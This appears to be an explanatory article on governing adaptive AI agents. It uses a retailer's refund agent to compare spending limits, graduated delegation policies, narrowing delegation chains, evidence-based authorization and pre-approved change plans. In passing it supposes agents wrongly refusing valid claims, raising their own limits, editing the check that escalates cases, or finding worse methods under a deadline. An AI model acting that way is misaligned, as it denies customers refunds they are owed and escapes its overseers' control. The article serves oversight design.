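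The retailer could set a daily budget of $2,000 for refunds that the agent approves alone. After 50 refunds of $40, the agent would have to ask an employee. All copies of the agent have to share the budget, because ten copies with separate budgets could spend $20,000 a day. But a faulty batch of lamps could exhaust the budget by noon and leave customers with valid claims waiting.

A spending limit also doesn't prevent wrongful refusals, which save the retailer money at first. The retailer should limit refusals too. For instance, if the agent normally refuses 10% of complaints, it could need an employee's approval for further refusals once the rate reaches 15%.

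### A written policy with graduated authority

Companies often leave an agent's limits scattered across prompts, tool settings and software, where managers may never see them together. For agents that pass their initial test, Arora and colleagues propose a written *delegation policy*. It covers the agent's purpose, authority, memory, coordination with others, testing and later changes.

The policy divides the agent's possible actions into three tiers. The agent may take *autonomous* actions alone, may only propose *advisory* ones, and may never take *prohibited* ones, whatever its instructions. The hospital agent may read charts and compare medication lists autonomously. It may draft discharge instructions for a clinician, but may not send them to the patient, sign a discharge order or change a standing medication order.

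The policy also says when the agent must stop. If information is still missing from a patient's chart after two hours, the hospital agent has to give up control. Without such a condition, an agent may keep trying, and one that has to halve the number of open complaints by Friday may find worse methods as the deadline approaches.

A similar policy for the refund agent would prohibit it from raising its own limit, editing the check that sends doubtful cases to an employee, or closing a complaint because the customer hasn't replied. Since a document can't stop an agent by itself, engineers still have to turn the policy into tool permissions, approval steps and monitoring. Arora and colleagues consider how to do this systematically an open research problem.

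The evidence for the proposal is slight. Two senior practitioners helped shape it, and Arora and colleagues worked through two examples, the hospital agent and a program that reviews code. They rejected an agent for the code review because a simpler use of an LLM would be enough. Nobody in their study used the policy to run a real agent.

### When an agent delegates to another agent

The refund agent may ask another agent to claim compensation from the courier. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that authority must narrow with each delegation. They also want every agent to have its own identity instead of using an employee's login, and to act only while it holds a valid delegation from a user.

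Suppose a manager who may approve refunds up to $5,000 lets the refund agent approve up to $200. The refund agent can let the courier agent read one delivery record for an hour, but can't give it access to the whole customer database, because the refund agent doesn't have that authority itself. The courier agent gets no power to pay refunds, since it doesn't need any.

Many applications use a standard called OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. The program receives a digital token containing a fixed list of what it may do. Ibrahim and Li would instead check the chain of delegation at each request, along with conditions such as the time or the network the agent is using. If the manager withdrew the refund agent's authority, the courier agent's next request would fail too.

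The chain also gives investigators a record that leads back to a person. Dykstra points out that nobody becomes responsible for an agent's approval unless an organisation has assigned the responsibility, so the retailer's record should show who granted each power, its limits, and which version of the agent used it.

The record of an agent's decisions should name someone who could have changed the agent's limits. If it names only the employee who clicked yes to 300 refunds, it may help a retailer blame the wrong person.

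Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, support their design with mathematical proofs and measure its speed on large artificial sets of permissions. This is good evidence that software can enforce such rules, but it doesn't show that a manager will choose sensible limits. Agents with narrower permissions can still influence one another through shared notes, so the retailer also has to control access to memory.

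### Authority that follows the evidence

All these limits can become outdated when the agent adapts. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes that an agent's authority should depend on the evidence that currently supports it. The principal sets a fixed ceiling, and the agent's actual authority can shrink, recover or grow below it.

Shajari distinguishes between evidence that is valid and evidence that still applies. A March test of the refund agent remains a valid record of how it behaved then, but if the agent has since acquired a new model or skill, the test may no longer be good evidence of how it behaves now. The system then identifies which conclusions depended on the test, checks whether other evidence supports them, and lowers the agent's authority if the principal's policy requires it. A new skill, however useful, never raises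 the upper limit on that authority.

Shajari built a prototype for a trading agent with a simulated broker. The principal's ceiling was $30,000 per order, and under normal conditions the policy allowed the agent to place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the market entered a state that earlier tests hadn't covered, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose practice trades. The agent itself hadn't changed, and it regained its earlier authority when the market returned to normal.

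The prototype also rejected an order that it had authorised before the agent's authority was reduced but had not yet sent to the broker. This matters for any agent whose actions wait in a queue. Changing the colours of a dashboard had no effect on the agent's authority, but replacing the model reduced it.

The limits depended on both the evidence and how much risk the policy tolerated. Given the same evidence, a cautious policy reduced the maximum order to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while a more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and should answer for that choice.

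Shajari tested the prototype only in controlled trading scenarios. He didn't test an agent that learned while working, or one that gradually earned more authority than it started with. The system also responds only to changes that someone has marked as relevant. If nobody at the retailer realises that notes about grateful customers affect refunds, those notes won't trigger a reduction. This is a serious limitation for adaptive agents, because people often don't know in advance which changes will matter.

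The proposal is still better than raising a limit just because nobody has complained. Before letting the agent handle custom-made furniture alone, the retailer could require 95% confidence that the agent makes serious errors in less than 0.5% of such cases. That would take about 600 checked furniture decisions without a serious error. After a major change to the agent, the retailer would restart the count.

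### Approving changes in advance

An adaptive agent would spend much of its time waiting if every change required a new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) avoids some of this delay for AI-enabled medical devices by reviewing planned changes in advance. In its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they will have. The agency reviews this plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

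Other changes may still need a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether they do. The European rules on high-risk systems similarly exempt changes that the provider has determined in advance.

A retailer could use the same approach for its refund agent. The plan might let the agent save notes about couriers and types of damage, as long as it still passes a nightly test on 2,000 old complaints. If the average refund, as a share of the price, rose by more than two percentage points, software would remove the new notes and alert an employee. The plan wouldn't cover notes about which customers deserve generosity.

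The retailer can't list every note in advance, but it can limit how far the notes may change the agent's decisions, so this approach suits an adaptive agent better. However, the test will miss changes in kinds of cases it doesn't include. The tests also have to be frequent, because an agent can get worse suddenly, as in Shao and colleagues' simulation.

The FDA's procedure carries more practical weight than the other proposals because the agency uses it for real products. But the agency's approval of a plan doesn't prove that devices changed under such plans harm fewer patients. Medical devices also usually have narrower tasks than office agents, so manufacturers can specify changes more precisely.

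### When to require a fresh approval

An employee can't approve every note an agent writes, but some changes undermine the reasons for the original approval. Arora and colleagues would retest an agent after every model upgrade, checking whether it still respects its limits and asks for help when it should, as well as whether it is accurate. Shajari adds changes to memory, tools, skills and the harness, and changes in the outside world. For the refund agent, sensible rules might be:

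| Change | What the retailer should do |
|---|---|
| A new tool, a higher limit, a new class of complaint or permission to delegate | Have a manager approve it before it takes effect |
| A new model or harness | Lower the limit until the agent passes its tests again and a manager approves it |
| An edit to the agent's instructions or to the check that sends cases to an employee | Have a manager approve the exact wording or code |
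| Notes and small tools that the plan allows | Test automatically, and require approval only if the results leave the agreed range |
| Conditions that the tests didn't cover, such as a wave of returns after a product recall | Lower the limit automatically, and have a manager decide when to restore it |
| The departure of the manager who granted the authority | Have a successor review and accept it, or let it expire |

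Under these rules, software can reduce the agent's authority by itself, but only a manager can increase it. This is stricter than Shajari's prototype, which restored authority automatically. The stricter rule seems justified until someone has tested gradual increases, because an unnecessary reduction mostly causes delays, while an unjustified increase lets the agent make mistakes that nobody checks.

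Sending more decisions to employees can still cause costly delays. If 300 of a retailer's 1,000 daily complaints involve refunds between $50 and $200, lowering the agent's limit from $200 to $50 gives employees 300 more cases to decide each day. At two minutes each, that is ten hours of extra work. If the retailer no longer has staff who can do this work, it will be tempted to raise the limit again before testing the agent.
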